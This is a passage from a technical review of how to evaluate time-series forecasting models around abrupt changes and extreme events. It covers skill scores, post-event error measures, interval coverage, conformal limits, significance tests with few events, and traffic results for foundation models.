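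$$\text{skill}_S=1-\frac{\text{MAE}_S^{\text{model}}}{\text{MAE}_S^{\text{reference}}}$$

The table applies both to models A and B from the earlier example, to a third model C and to a reference that repeats the last value:

| Forecast | Miss in calm windows | Miss at changes | Ratio | Skill at changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 10.0 | −5% |
| B | 2.5 | 12 | 4.8 | 37% |
| C | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | −5% |
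| Reference | 3 | 19 | 6.3 | 0% |

C has the lowest ratio only because it is very inaccurate in calm windows. At changes it is just as inaccurate as A, whose ratio is five times as high.

The same thing happens with real traffic. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the model Chronos-T5 forecast speeds in Los Angeles an hour ahead with an MAE of 5.77 mph overall and 9.83 mph in transitions, 1.7 times as much. The reference, which drew its forecasts from each sensor's own history, had an MAE of 12.90 mph overall and 9.47 mph in transitions. Its ratio of transition error to overall error, the ratio used here, is only 0.7, which makes it look very robust. Skill gives a more sensible comparison, with Chronos-T5 55% better than the reference overall and 4% worse in transitions. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the three foundation models had a skill of between −3% and 0% in transitions. They added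 nothing over the reference there, but this is a weaker criticism than saying they failed where a simple method succeeded.

Skill depends on the reference, particularly after a jump. Suppose daily sales rise from 10 to 30 and stay near 30. Three days later, a seasonal-naive forecast still repeats last week's 10 and misses by 20. A model that forecasts 22 misses by 8, so its skill is 60%. Repeating the last value would have missed by about 1, so against that reference the model's skill is −700%. Testers should therefore include the last value among the references when checking whether a model has adapted. Dividing total errors is also safer than averaging the ratios from single cases, because the reference will sometimes be exactly right by luck and make a ratio infinite.

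### Delay after a change

A segment average does not show when the errors occurred. To see how fast a model adjusts, the tester can line up the forecasts on the event. Let $\tau_i$ be the start of change $i$, $k$ the number of values since the change that the model has received, and $h$ the number of steps ahead. The average error over $N$ changes is then

$$E_h(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|y_{\tau_i+k-1+h}-\hat y_{\tau_i+k-1+h}\big|$$

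where each forecast has its origin at $\tau_i+k-1$. As an example, take a series without noise that jumps from 10 to 30, and two simple methods that forecast one step ahead:

| New values received ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, mean of the last five values | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 60 |
| Error, median of the last five values | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

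Both methods accumulate the same total error, but the median adjusts fully after three new values and the mean only after five. The total doesn't show this difference, so it is worth plotting the whole error curve, or at least reporting how many new values a model needs before its error returns to near its usual level in calm periods. The error at $k=0$ belongs in a separate column because no model can avoid it when the jump is unforeseeable.

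### TailAUC and ExcessAUC

Zhang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *L-Drive*, turned such sums into two measures. L-Drive is a neural network that they designed to react faster to changes and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They calculate the measures as follows:

1. They merge the rolling forecasts of the test period into a single path, with one prediction for each time step, and compute the absolute error $e_t$ at every step.
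2. They take the differences between successive true values and combine them across all the series in the dataset into one change score per step.
3. Steps whose score exceeds the 90th percentile become events. A minimum gap between events prevents one change from counting several times.
4. TailAUC adds up the errors in a window of fixed length $W$ after an event at $\tau$. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", here the curve of errors.)
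5. The model's mean absolute error over all non-event steps serves as its calm baseline $b$, and ExcessAUC adds up only the part of each error above it.

$$\text{TailAUC}=\sum_{j=0}^{W-1}e_{\tau+j}\qquad\qquad \text{ExcessAUC}=\sum_{j=0}^{W-1}\max(e_{\tau+j}-b,\,0)$$

If a model's errors after an event are 20, 12 and 6, its TailAUC is 38. With a calm error of 1, its ExcessAUC is 19 + 11 + 5 = 35. A model with the same three errors and a calm error of 4 has an ExcessAUC of 26. A model can therefore improve its ExcessAUC by being worse in calm periods, as it can with the ratio. This may have happened with the 96-step forecasts on the solar-power data, where iTransformer had the highest TailAUC of the three models tested (7.24, against 6.43 for L-Drive and 5.98 for TimeBridge) but the lowest ExcessAUC (3.61, against 4.22 and 4.50).

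The table compares the average squared errors with TailAUC. ETTh1 contains hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, and EPF contains electricity prices from five markets.

| Dataset | MSE: L-Drive | MSE: TimeBridge | MSE: iTransformer | TailAUC: L-Drive | TailAUC: TimeBridge | TailAUC: iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.424 | 0.438 | 0.463 | 95.94 | 119.98 | 110.75 |
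| EPF | 0.168 | 0.209 | 0.189 | 2.37 | 4.08 | 9.71 |
| Weather | 0.235 | 0.254 | 0.258 | 25.20 | 26.25 | 30.49 |
| Solar | 0.230 | 0.227 | 0.233 | 22.69 | 23.29 | 29.00 |

On ETTh1, TimeBridge's squared error is 5% lower than iTransformer's, but its TailAUC is 8% higher. On electricity prices, iTransformer has the lower squared error but more than twice TimeBridge's TailAUC. So a model with a lower average error can still accumulate more error after large changes.

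It is unclear how much of this is delay. The ETTh1 figures are averages over four horizons from 96 to 720 steps, and the sums grow with the horizon. TimeBridge's TailAUC rises from 25.42 at the shortest horizon to 293.80 at the longest, which makes up 61% of the total. At 96 steps, TimeBridge and iTransformer are almost level (25.42 against 25.05), and TimeBridge has the slightly better ExcessAUC. Divided by TimeBridge's average error, the sums equal about 65 ordinary steps at the shortest horizon and 611 at the longest, so the window probably lengthens with the horizon, to several weeks of hourly data. Over a window that long, ordinary forecast errors hide slow adjustment to a single event. The merged path makes delay even harder to isolate, because with a horizon of 720 hours, the prediction for the hour after a jump can be almost a month old, and its error then reflects a change the model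 could not have known about.

The events are also defined from outcomes, and a percentile rule can mark regular daily rises as changes. Combining the series into one score can hide a jump that affects only one of them. In the Belgian electricity market, iTransformer's MAE is 3% higher than L-Drive's (0.172 against 0.167), but its TailAUC is three times as high (8.36 against 2.70). This looks odd, so someone should rerun the comparison before relying on it.

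Zhang, Chen and Wang designed both the measures and the model that scores best on them, and they applied the measures to only two of the nine other models they compared it with. All three models had been trained on the datasets used in the comparison, so the results do not show how zero-shot foundation models behave.

### Worst cases

Some scores look for a model's failures without any segment labels. The expected shortfall, which Cerqueira and colleagues borrowed from financial risk analysis, averages the worst share $\alpha$ of a model's errors. If $L_1\ge L_2\ge\dots\ge L_n$ are its errors on $n$ series or windows, and $m$ is $\alpha n$ rounded down, then

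$$\text{ES}_\alpha=\frac{L_1+L_2+\dots+L_m}{m}$$

In 100 windows, model A misses by 20 five times and by 2 otherwise, while model B misses by 12 five times and by 2.5 otherwise. The expected shortfall, here the average of the ten worst misses, is 11 for A and 7.25 for B. The 0.9 quantile of the errors is a simpler measure, but it is lower for A (2, against 2.5 for B) because the large misses are only the top 5% of errors. If A's five large misses were 200 instead of 20, its 0.9 quantile would still be 2, while its expected shortfall would rise to 101.

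In ModelRadar, the gradient-boosting method LightGBM did poorly on average error but had the second-lowest expected shortfall, behind NHITS. However, expected shortfall is calculated on each model's own worst tenth of cases. Two models could have identical scores even if one fails at price spikes and the other on public holidays. The score therefore shows that a model fails badly somewhere, but not that it fails at changes. To compare models on the same cases, the cases have to be chosen by a common rule, such as the seasonal-naive errors that define ModelRadar's "hardest" series.

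A model can also achieve a low expected shortfall by hedging. On the motorway where traffic stays at 60 mph with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls to 15 mph, a constant forecast of 60 mph is off by 45 mph on the worst fifth of mornings. A constant forecast of 37.5 mph is off by 22.5 mph every morning. This halves the expected shortfall but raises the MAE from 9 to 22.5 mph, and the predicted speed never occurs.

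If segments do have labels, the tester can look for each model's worst segment. Hard segments would dominate a comparison of raw errors, so Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, divided each method's error by that of the best method in the same segment and took the maximum:

$$\text{worst ratio}_m=\max_s\frac{E_{m,s}}{\min_{m'}E_{m',s}}$$

They generated 200 series for each of 36 scenarios, combining nine known processes with four series lengths, and compared 12-step forecasts by MASE. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in any scenario. The worst ratio was 2.22 for automatically fitted ARIMA models and between 2.18 and 3.06 for four other foundation models, so not all foundation models have a good worst case.

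This score depends on which segments are included. Without the two scenarios with only two seasonal cycles of history, ARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62. The worst ratio also tends to come from the segment where the method had the most bad luck. Ebrahim and El-Kotory checked for part of this bias by choosing the best method on half of the series and measuring the ratio on the other half. TimesFM-3's worst ratio barely changed, at 1.32. That is reassuring for scenarios with 200 series each, but real segments often contain only a handful of changes.

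### Coverage by segment, and the price of width

An interval can fail even where the point forecast looks no worse than any other. Overall coverage can hide this failure too. If a 90% interval contains 95% of the true values in calm periods, which make up nine tenths of cases, and only 45% in the rest, its overall coverage is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. A milder case occurred in the simulated series. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered between 80% and 83% of the values at every series length when averaged over the nine processes, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%.

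*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) looks for such cancellation in 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval. The study measures the gap between the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile and that quantile's nominal level. This gap was 40% larger on average when computed separately for each forecast step than when the steps were pooled. The study also groups forecasts by their predicted value, which is a fair way to select cases because the prediction is known in advance. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion on roads in Seattle, 29% of the actual speeds were above its 0.9 quantile, instead of the expected 10%. The average hid this because the errors at high predicted speeds were in the opposite direction.

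Counting misses above and below the interval separately also helps, because after an upward jump they may all lie above it. An 80% interval with 20% of outcomes above it and none below has the correct coverage, but outcomes exceed its upper limit twice as often as they should.

A tester can start without labels by tracking interval coverage over time. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) does this for three foundation models on daily bike rentals, over 100 forecasts at a time. Coverage can also dip by chance. Even if a 90% interval is perfectly calibrated and the forecasts are independent, coverage over 100 forecasts has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so it will occasionally fall to 84%.

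High coverage is easy to achieve with very wide intervals. One of the nine simulated processes has a jump of ten times the noise level, 70% of the way through the history. The classical methods treated the jump as evidence of large random fluctuations, and their 80% intervals covered 97% to 100% of the later values. TimesFM-3 covered 83% to 89% with intervals about half as wide. The interval score combines both aspects. For an interval from $\ell$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

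$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-\ell)+\frac2\alpha\,(\ell-y)_+ +\frac2\alpha\,(y-u)_+$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ is zero for negative values, and lower is better. For a 90% interval, every unit by which the outcome lies outside costs 20. Suppose an interval of width 20 contains eight of ten outcomes and misses the other two by 5. Its average score is 20 + 2 × 20 × 5/10 = 40, which is better than the 60 of an interval three times as wide that contains them all. If the two misses were 15 instead of 5, the narrow interval would score 80 and lose. On the series with the jump, TimesFM-3 had the best interval score at all four lengths. The score can't tell the user whether a high value comes from width or from misses, so coverage and average width belong beside it.

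In segments chosen by outcome, exaggerated forecasts get better interval scores, just as they get better CRPS values. If there is a jam on 4% of mornings, the correct 90% interval contains only 60 mph. On a morning with a jam at 15 mph, that interval scores 20 × 45 = 900, while an interval from 15 to 60 scores 45. Over all mornings, the correct interval does better, averaging 36 against 45 for the wide one. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this problem because it scores every morning.

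Coverage on such segments is still useful when compared with a reference forecast's coverage. In Bay Area transitions, Chronos-Bolt's 90% intervals for speeds an hour ahead covered 54.9% of the values, while those of the reference, a forecast from each sensor's history, covered 81.7%. Their average errors were almost identical (11.11 and 11.05 mph), so segment skill alone would not have revealed the difference. Even the reference fell short of 90%, as expected when cases are selected by their outcomes. The reference's intervals may also have been wider, so a fair comparison would need the widths of both.

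### Why no method can promise coverage in every condition

It would be convenient to have a method that guarantees 90% coverage under all conditions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why this is impossible without assumptions about the data. They give the example of a doctor who tells each patient by how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the doctor's ranges are right for 95% of all patients, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. A stronger promise would be 95% for every exact combination $x$ of age, family history and symptoms:

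$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge1-\alpha\quad\text{for every distribution and almost every }x$$

If the conditions vary continuously, no exact combination occurs twice. The past data contain no patient just like the new one, and unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, the new patient might respond completely differently. Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman proved that an interval that allows for every such possibility must be infinitely long on average. In forecasting, the exact condition is the whole context window, and a window of several hundred measurements almost never repeats.

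A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. Barber and colleagues prove that weakening the requirement this way hardly helps. Because the group isn't specified in advance, the method must allow for one that contains all of its misses. Misses may then make up at most 5% of that tenth, or 0.5% of all cases, so the method can do essentially no better than to produce 99.5% intervals for every case. For groups as small as 1% of the cases, it would need 99.95% intervals.

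Coverage is possible for a few groups named in advance because each group has its own past cases. The simplest method is split conformal prediction within the group. The tester sorts the model's absolute errors on $n$ past cases and uses the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest as the distance from the forecast to each end of the interval. With 19 past errors and a target of 90%, this is the 18th smallest. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks, so the interval contains the outcome with probability 18/20, or 90%. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine recorded changes. With fewer, the required rank is larger than $n$ and the interval is infinite. With exactly nine, the distance is the largest past error.

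Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extended this to groups that overlap, such as "weekend" and "jump in the last three hours". For a list $\mathcal G$ of groups and $n$ past cases, the simpler version of their method keeps the coverage in each group $G$ between $1-\alpha$ and

$$1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal G|}{(n+1)\,P(X\in G)}$$

With five groups and 10,000 past cases, a group that makes up 2% of the cases has coverage between 90% and 92.5%. With 1,000 past cases, the upper limit is above 100%, so the formula no longer rules out intervals that are far too wide. These guarantees are also averages over all the sets of past cases the tester might have collected, and coverage for one particular set can be lower. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound on this shortfall that is inversely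 proportional to the group's share of the cases, so the guarantee is weakest for rare changes.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends group coverage to groups that depend partly on the outcome. When changes give no warning, this guarantee requires wide intervals even when no change occurs. On the motorway, mornings before a jam look like all the others, so to cover 90% of jams, the interval would have to include 15 mph on about nine mornings out of ten.

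All these methods assume that new cases come from the same distribution as past ones, and a permanent break violates this assumption. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) studied university intake before and after a regulatory reform. Its 90% intervals, calibrated on 2024, covered 89.3% of outcomes that year but only 74.6% in 2025, after the reform. The average error rose by 63%, but the intervals became 22% narrower because the model that set their width had been trained on an unusually calm year. Intervals of constant width did better, covering 83.3% of outcomes overall, but their coverage was 92.0% in one fifth of the cases and 65.8% in another. Adaptive conformal inference widens the intervals after misses, so it can respond to such a break only once the misses have begun.

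## Comparing models when there are few events

One model can score better than another in a segment by luck, even when the segment contains many scored values. Suppose a storm slows traffic for three hours on a network with 300 sensors. If a model makes a new 12-step forecast for every sensor every five minutes, the storm contributes 300 × 36 × 12 = 129,600 errors. These errors are far from independent, because neighbouring steps fall in the same slow traffic, overlapping forecasts predict the same moments, and every sensor records the same storm. A model that happens to suit this storm will score well on most of these values and may still do badly in the next storm.

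### The effective number of events

Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out their usual correction, the design effect, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size:

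$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{variance between events}}{\text{variance between events}+\text{variance within events}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of windows, $m$ the number of windows per event and $\rho$ the correlation within an event. If all windows of an event give the same result, $\rho$ is 1 and each event counts once. The table shows what happens with 12 events of 40 windows each, and with some variations:

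| Events | Windows per event | Windows in total | $\rho$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 0.1 | 98 |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 0.8 | 14.9 |
| 12 | 400 | 4,800 | 0.8 | 15.0 |
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 0.8 | 29.6 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the 480 windows give an effective sample size of about 15. Doubling the number of events doubles this size even if the total number of windows stays the same, whereas using ten times as many windows per event barely increases it.

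To compare two models, forecasters should first compute the difference between their errors in each window, and then check how strongly these differences, rather than the errors themselves, correlate within events. Suppose model A misses by 22 and model B by 20 in a severe storm, and A by 7 and B by 5 in a mild one. The errors vary greatly between storms, but the difference is 2 both times. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, makes a similar distinction. Its 2,400 answers are equivalent to only 407 independent ones, because many of them respond to the same prompt. But every language model answered every prompt, so the paper doesn't reduce the sample size this way when it compares the models.

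A simple way to do this is to average the differences within each event and run a t-test on the averages. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, recommend such a test for blocks of consecutive forecasts, and each event can serve as a block. With $K$ events whose average differences are $\bar d_1,\dots,\bar d_K$, the statistic is

$$t=\frac{\sqrt K\,\bar d}{s},\qquad s^2=\frac1{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar d_k-\bar d)^2$$

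and its critical value comes from the t-distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. Suppose B's error is 2 mph lower than A's on average, and the differences have a variance of 16 between events and 4 within them, so $\rho$ is 0.8. If we treat the 480 windows as independent, the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from 1.6 to 2.4 mph. The t-test on 12 event averages gives −0.5 to 4.5 mph, so A could be the better model.

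Clustered standard errors are an alternative. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for tests of language models with related questions. The formula adds the covariance between results in the same cluster to the usual variance. However, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, and few datasets contain that many separate crises. The paper warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

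With very few events, no method can establish a difference between two models. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win any event, so the chance that one of them wins all five events is 2/32, or 6.25%. Even winning all five is therefore not significant at the 5% level under this sign test. Winning all six of six events is significant, because the chance of that is 3.1%.

### Resampling by event or by day

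Bootstrapping shows how much a result depends on the particular events in the test. The tester draws 12 events at random from the 12 available, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn event keeps all of its windows. The tester recomputes the comparison, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. For a series without marked events, the tester can draw whole days or weeks instead, as long as the period chosen is longer than a typical disturbance.

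Bishi and colleagues show that the estimated uncertainty depends heavily on whether sensors or days are resampled. When they resampled the sensors in the LargeST-SD traffic data 1,000 times, the agreement between the models' weekday and weekend rankings was $\tau=0.333$ every time, which suggests no uncertainty. When they resampled days instead, the interval ran from 0.20 to 0.47. Resampling days also gave an interval of 13% to 45% for the increase in Chronos-2's weekend error, and an interval of −2% to 20%, which includes zero, for TimesFM's.

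Resampling the sensors can show that the result doesn't depend on a few roads, but not that it would hold on other weekends, because the sensors all recorded the same ones. Each model forecast about 60 million values on this dataset, which across 716 sensors and 12 steps is about 7,000 forecast origins, or 73 days of quarter-hourly forecasts. The test period therefore contained only about ten Saturdays, and the failure occurred almost entirely on Saturdays. The change in ranking still seems real, because even the upper end of the interval, 0.47, is far from 1.

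Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few events. For the average of 12 events, the usual bootstrap gives an interval about 15% narrower than the t-test does. Resampling also can't produce a kind of event that never occurred in the test period. If one storm lasts two days, both days belong in the same resampling block.

### Diebold-Mariano: is the average loss equal?

Economists have compared forecasts with formal tests for decades, most often with the one by Diebold and Mariano. Let $d_t$ be the loss of model A minus the loss of model B at time $t$, where the loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or any other score. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero. Over $T$ time steps, the statistic is

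$$\text{DM}=\frac{\sqrt T\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=c_0+2\sum_{l=1}^{M}\frac{M-l}{M}\,c_l$$

Here $c_0$ is the variance of the differences and $c_l$ is the covariance between differences $l$ steps apart. The covariance terms correct for the similarity of neighbouring steps. In large samples, the usual limits of ±1.96 apply.

The test has a surprising weakness at abrupt changes. Suppose the models are equally accurate except at one step, where A's loss is larger by $D$. The average difference is $D/T$ and the standard deviation is about $D/\sqrt T$, so the statistic is about

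$$\frac{\sqrt T\cdot D/T}{D/\sqrt T}=1$$

however large $D$ is. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove this for large samples and show that such a step can even hide a steady difference in the rest of the data. In a revised version, Iacone and colleagues compare professional forecasters' estimates of US GDP for the current quarter with a naive estimate of no growth. From 2000 to 2019, the professionals' root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) was 47% of the naive one, and the DM statistic was a highly significant −5.76. With the first three quarters of 2020 included, the ratio improved to 40%, because the professionals followed the COVID shock quite well. Yet the statistic shrank to −1.75, which is not significant.

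The test is also less reliable in short samples. In simulations with 80 differences and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, a common version indicated a difference between equally good forecasts in 11.8% of cases instead of 5%. A larger $M$ with adjusted critical values reduced this to 7%. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that the standard estimate of $\sigma^2$ is often negative for forecasts several steps ahead, and the statistic then can't be calculated.

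Iacone and colleagues advise forecasters to exclude brief, extreme periods from the test. That makes sense for judging ordinary performance, but a study of abrupt changes then has to analyse the excluded periods separately. For a single event on a known date, they use the S test, which compares the loss difference at the event with its usual variation in calm periods. It can show that the gap between the models was exceptional in 2020, but one event is weak evidence of which model will do better in the next crisis. If there are several events, the t-test on event averages is better. It tests the same hypothesis as the Diebold-Mariano test, but uses events instead of time steps as observations.

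### Giacomini-White: can we tell in advance which model will do better?

Two models can be equally good on average while each is better in its own circumstances. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, therefore test whether information available at the forecast origin predicts the difference in loss. As Fossati (2017), in *Testing for State-Dependent Predictive Ability*, describes it, the tester fits a regression and checks whether all of its coefficients are zero:

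$$d_{t+h}=\beta'X_t+u_{t+h},\qquad H_0:\beta=0,\qquad W=\hat\beta'\,\hat V^{-1}\hat\beta$$

$X_t$ contains a constant and any variables that might matter, such as recent volatility, and $\hat V$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients. Under the null hypothesis, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients. If $X_t$ contains only the constant, the test amounts to the Diebold-Mariano test.

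This test suits advance labels. Model A missed by 2 in calm windows and 20 at changes, while model B missed by 2.5 and 12. If an advance label identified the change windows perfectly, the regression would give a constant of −0.5 and a coefficient of 8.5 on the label. Giacomini and White suggest using such a regression to choose the forecast for each occasion. Using A in calm windows and B at changes would give an average error of 2.5, compared with 2.9 for A alone. Real labels are less accurate, so the gain would be smaller.

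The test can't help with changes that give no warning, because then nothing in $X_t$ predicts the difference. Its null hypothesis is also very strict if it covers everything known at the origin. For squared error and forecasts $f_A$ and $f_B$,

$$(y-f_A)^2-(y-f_B)^2=(f_B-f_A)(2y-f_A-f_B)$$

so the expected difference is zero only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between the forecasts. Zhu and Timmermann conclude that this hypothesis almost never holds. A significant result is therefore interesting only if the tester chose a few meaningful variables for $X_t$ and reports how much they matter. An insignificant result isn't strong evidence either, since McCracken (2020), in a paper also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found that the test typically has low power.

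Its simplest version also assumes that successive differences are uncorrelated. In Zhu and Timmermann's most extreme simulation, with 100 strongly skewed observations, this version detected a difference between equally good forecasts 53% of the time, compared with 12% for a t-test on the averages of two blocks. After a jump, the errors of successive forecasts are usually correlated, so testers should compute $\hat V$ treating each event as a cluster, or average each day's losses before computing it.

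### Giacomini-Rossi: does the better model change over time?

Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, look for periods in which one model is better, without needing a label. Their fluctuation test computes the Diebold-Mariano statistic over a moving window of $m$ steps:

$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1}d_j$$

The null hypothesis is that the models are equally good at every point in time, and the test rejects it if $|F_t|$ crosses a boundary anywhere. At the 5% level, the boundary is higher than the 1.96 used for a single test because there are many chances to cross it. It is 3.01 if the window covers 30% of the test period and 3.39 if it covers 10%.

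The test is useful after a permanent break, when one model may do better for months. Iacone and colleagues compared its power with that of the other tests in 10,000 simulations of 80 periods. In some of those periods, one forecaster's input had four times the noise variance of the other's. The table shows how often each test found a difference:

| Periods with the extra noise | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation test | S test |
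|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 100% | 99% | 5% |
| Last 20 | 55% | 88% | 15% |
| Last one only | 5% | 3% | 43% |

Results near 5% are no better than chance. A shorter window helps with brief events, but it contains so few values that the critical values become unreliable.

Short, recurring events are also difficult, because each window mixes them with calm periods. Fossati simulated 224 quarters of growth using the actual dates of US recessions, and compared two models' forecasts for the last 124 quarters, from 1985 to 2015. One model was better in recessions and worse in expansions. Neither the Diebold-Mariano test nor the fluctuation test detected a difference over the 124 quarters, but separate tests for recessions and expansions detected both differences. The period contains only three recessions, which is enough in a simulation where every recession has the same effect. In real data, three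 recessions count as only three events, and the official dates are outcome-based labels. Fossati's own test doesn't need these dates, because it uses the loss differences to estimate when the better model changes.

### The danger of trying many slices

A tester who checks weekends, holidays, jumps and spikes, with several thresholds for each, will probably find a segment in which some model fails. If two models are equally good and the tester compares them on 20 independent segments, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

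The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 20 slices, each p-value must be below 0.25%. With 12 events, the t-statistic has to exceed about 3.9 instead of 2.2. With eight events, even a model that won every one would fall short on the sign test, with a p-value of 0.8%. Holm's method, which is somewhat less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Comparing many models also adds tests, since ten models form 45 pairs. One solution is the model confidence set, which *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) uses alongside other tests. It starts with all models, tests whether they are equally good, drops the worst if they are not, and repeats until the remaining models no longer differ significantly.

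These corrections only work if the tester counts every comparison, including unpublished ones. Searching for the threshold that best separates good from bad performance is also a form of multiple testing. The usual critical values don't apply when the threshold is unknown, so Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan developed a test for this case in *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*.

It is better to fix the labels, thresholds, main score and main comparison before seeing any errors, and to publish them with a date. Bishi and colleagues registered five predictions on 8 June 2026. One held in part, two failed and two went untested. They changed one prediction on 4 July, after early results undermined its premise, and disclosed the change. Readers can therefore see which findings the team expected and which it found later.

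Testers should repeat the analysis with other thresholds and publish all the results, because even a threshold fixed in advance may be a poor choice. When Bishi and colleagues lengthened or shortened the peak hours, or shifted them by an hour, forecasts still improved off-peak in all eleven cases they could test. Their comparison between areas in LargeST-SD was more fragile. When they divided the sensors into five areas, errors were about 26% lower in the one they held out, but with other numbers of areas, the errors there could be higher instead. The number of areas is arbitrary, so nobody should draw conclusions from a result that depends on it.

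### What a report on a segment must state

- The exact rule for the labels, with all settings, and whether it used any values from after the forecast origin.
- Whether the change lay in the context window or the horizon, and how many new values the model had received.
- The number of separate events, as well as the number of windows, steps and series, and the rule for deciding when two disturbances count as one event.
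- The segment's share of all windows, and each model's error both in the segment and overall.
- The errors of simple reference forecasts on the same cases, including one that repeats the last value.
- For outcome-based labels, the number of false alarms or a threshold-weighted score over all cases.
- The coverage and average width of the prediction intervals in the segment.
- The difference between the models at each event, so that readers can see whether one event decides the result.
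- A confidence interval for the difference, and whether it comes from resampling events, days or sensors.
- Every slice, threshold, score and model that the testers tried, which of them they had fixed in advance, and how they corrected for the number of comparisons.
- The results with other reasonable thresholds.
- Whether the models could have trained on the test data or on other series from the same period.

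## Evidence from traffic, cloud, energy and economic data

Researchers have tested zero-shot foundation models on many kinds of difficult real data, but few scored abrupt changes or extreme values separately. Those few used data on motorway speeds, electricity prices and New Zealand's economic growth during the pandemic. Others averaged errors over whole series that are hard to forecast, which gives weaker evidence about abrupt changes because a series can be hard to forecast for other reasons. Most of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't cover TimesFM-3, Timestral or Chronos-3.

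### Traffic on the verge of a jam

Wang and colleagues studied switches between regimes most directly. They used two sets of traffic speeds, METR-LA (207 sensors on Los Angeles freeways, March to June 2012) and PEMS-BAY (325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, January to May 2017). For each dataset, they took the 50 sensors that had most often recorded speeds below 25 mph in the training period. They then drew three random subsets of 30 sensors and tested the models on 50 windows per subset. They chose the sensors using only training data, so the choice doesn't bias the test, but the results apply to congested roads rather than the whole network.

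The three zero-shot models were Chronos-T5 and Chronos-Bolt, both from Amazon, and Moirai 1.1 from Salesforce. Each received the last 14 hours of a single sensor's speeds and forecast 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a lookup from each sensor's training data. If the speed is now 55 mph, the lookup draws 100 values from the speeds that followed an hour after earlier readings of 55 mph. It involves no forecasting model at all. These are the results at the one-hour horizon, where a transition is any period that is neither above 55 mph nor below 25 mph throughout:

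| Dataset | Forecast | MAE overall (mph) | MAE in transitions (mph) | Coverage of 90% intervals in transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY | Lookup | 3.11 | 11.05 | 81.7% |
| | Chronos-T5 | 3.07 | 11.04 | 65.0% |
| | Chronos-Bolt | 3.04 | 11.11 | 54.9% |
| | Moirai 1.1 | 3.09 | 11.33 | 71.6% |
| METR-LA | Lookup | 12.90 | 9.47 | 81.6% |
| | Chronos-T5 | 5.77 | 9.83 | 68.2% |
| | Chronos-Bolt | 6.20 | 9.99 | 68.6% |
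| | Moirai 1.1 | 5.84 | 9.72 | 80.3% |

During transitions, the lookup's point forecasts were about as inaccurate as the models'. Wang and colleagues explain that neither can predict which way the traffic will go, so these errors are not evidence of a weakness specific to foundation models.

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the lookup is far less accurate overall holds only in Los Angeles. In the Bay Area, its overall error was within 0.07 mph of the best model's, so the foundation models' point forecasts there added almost nothing to a table of past speeds. The Los Angeles result is odd because the lookup's error was higher overall than in transitions. Its error must therefore have been higher still in free-flowing or congested traffic, which should be easier to forecast. The paper doesn't explain this, and a fault in the data or the lookup could be the cause.

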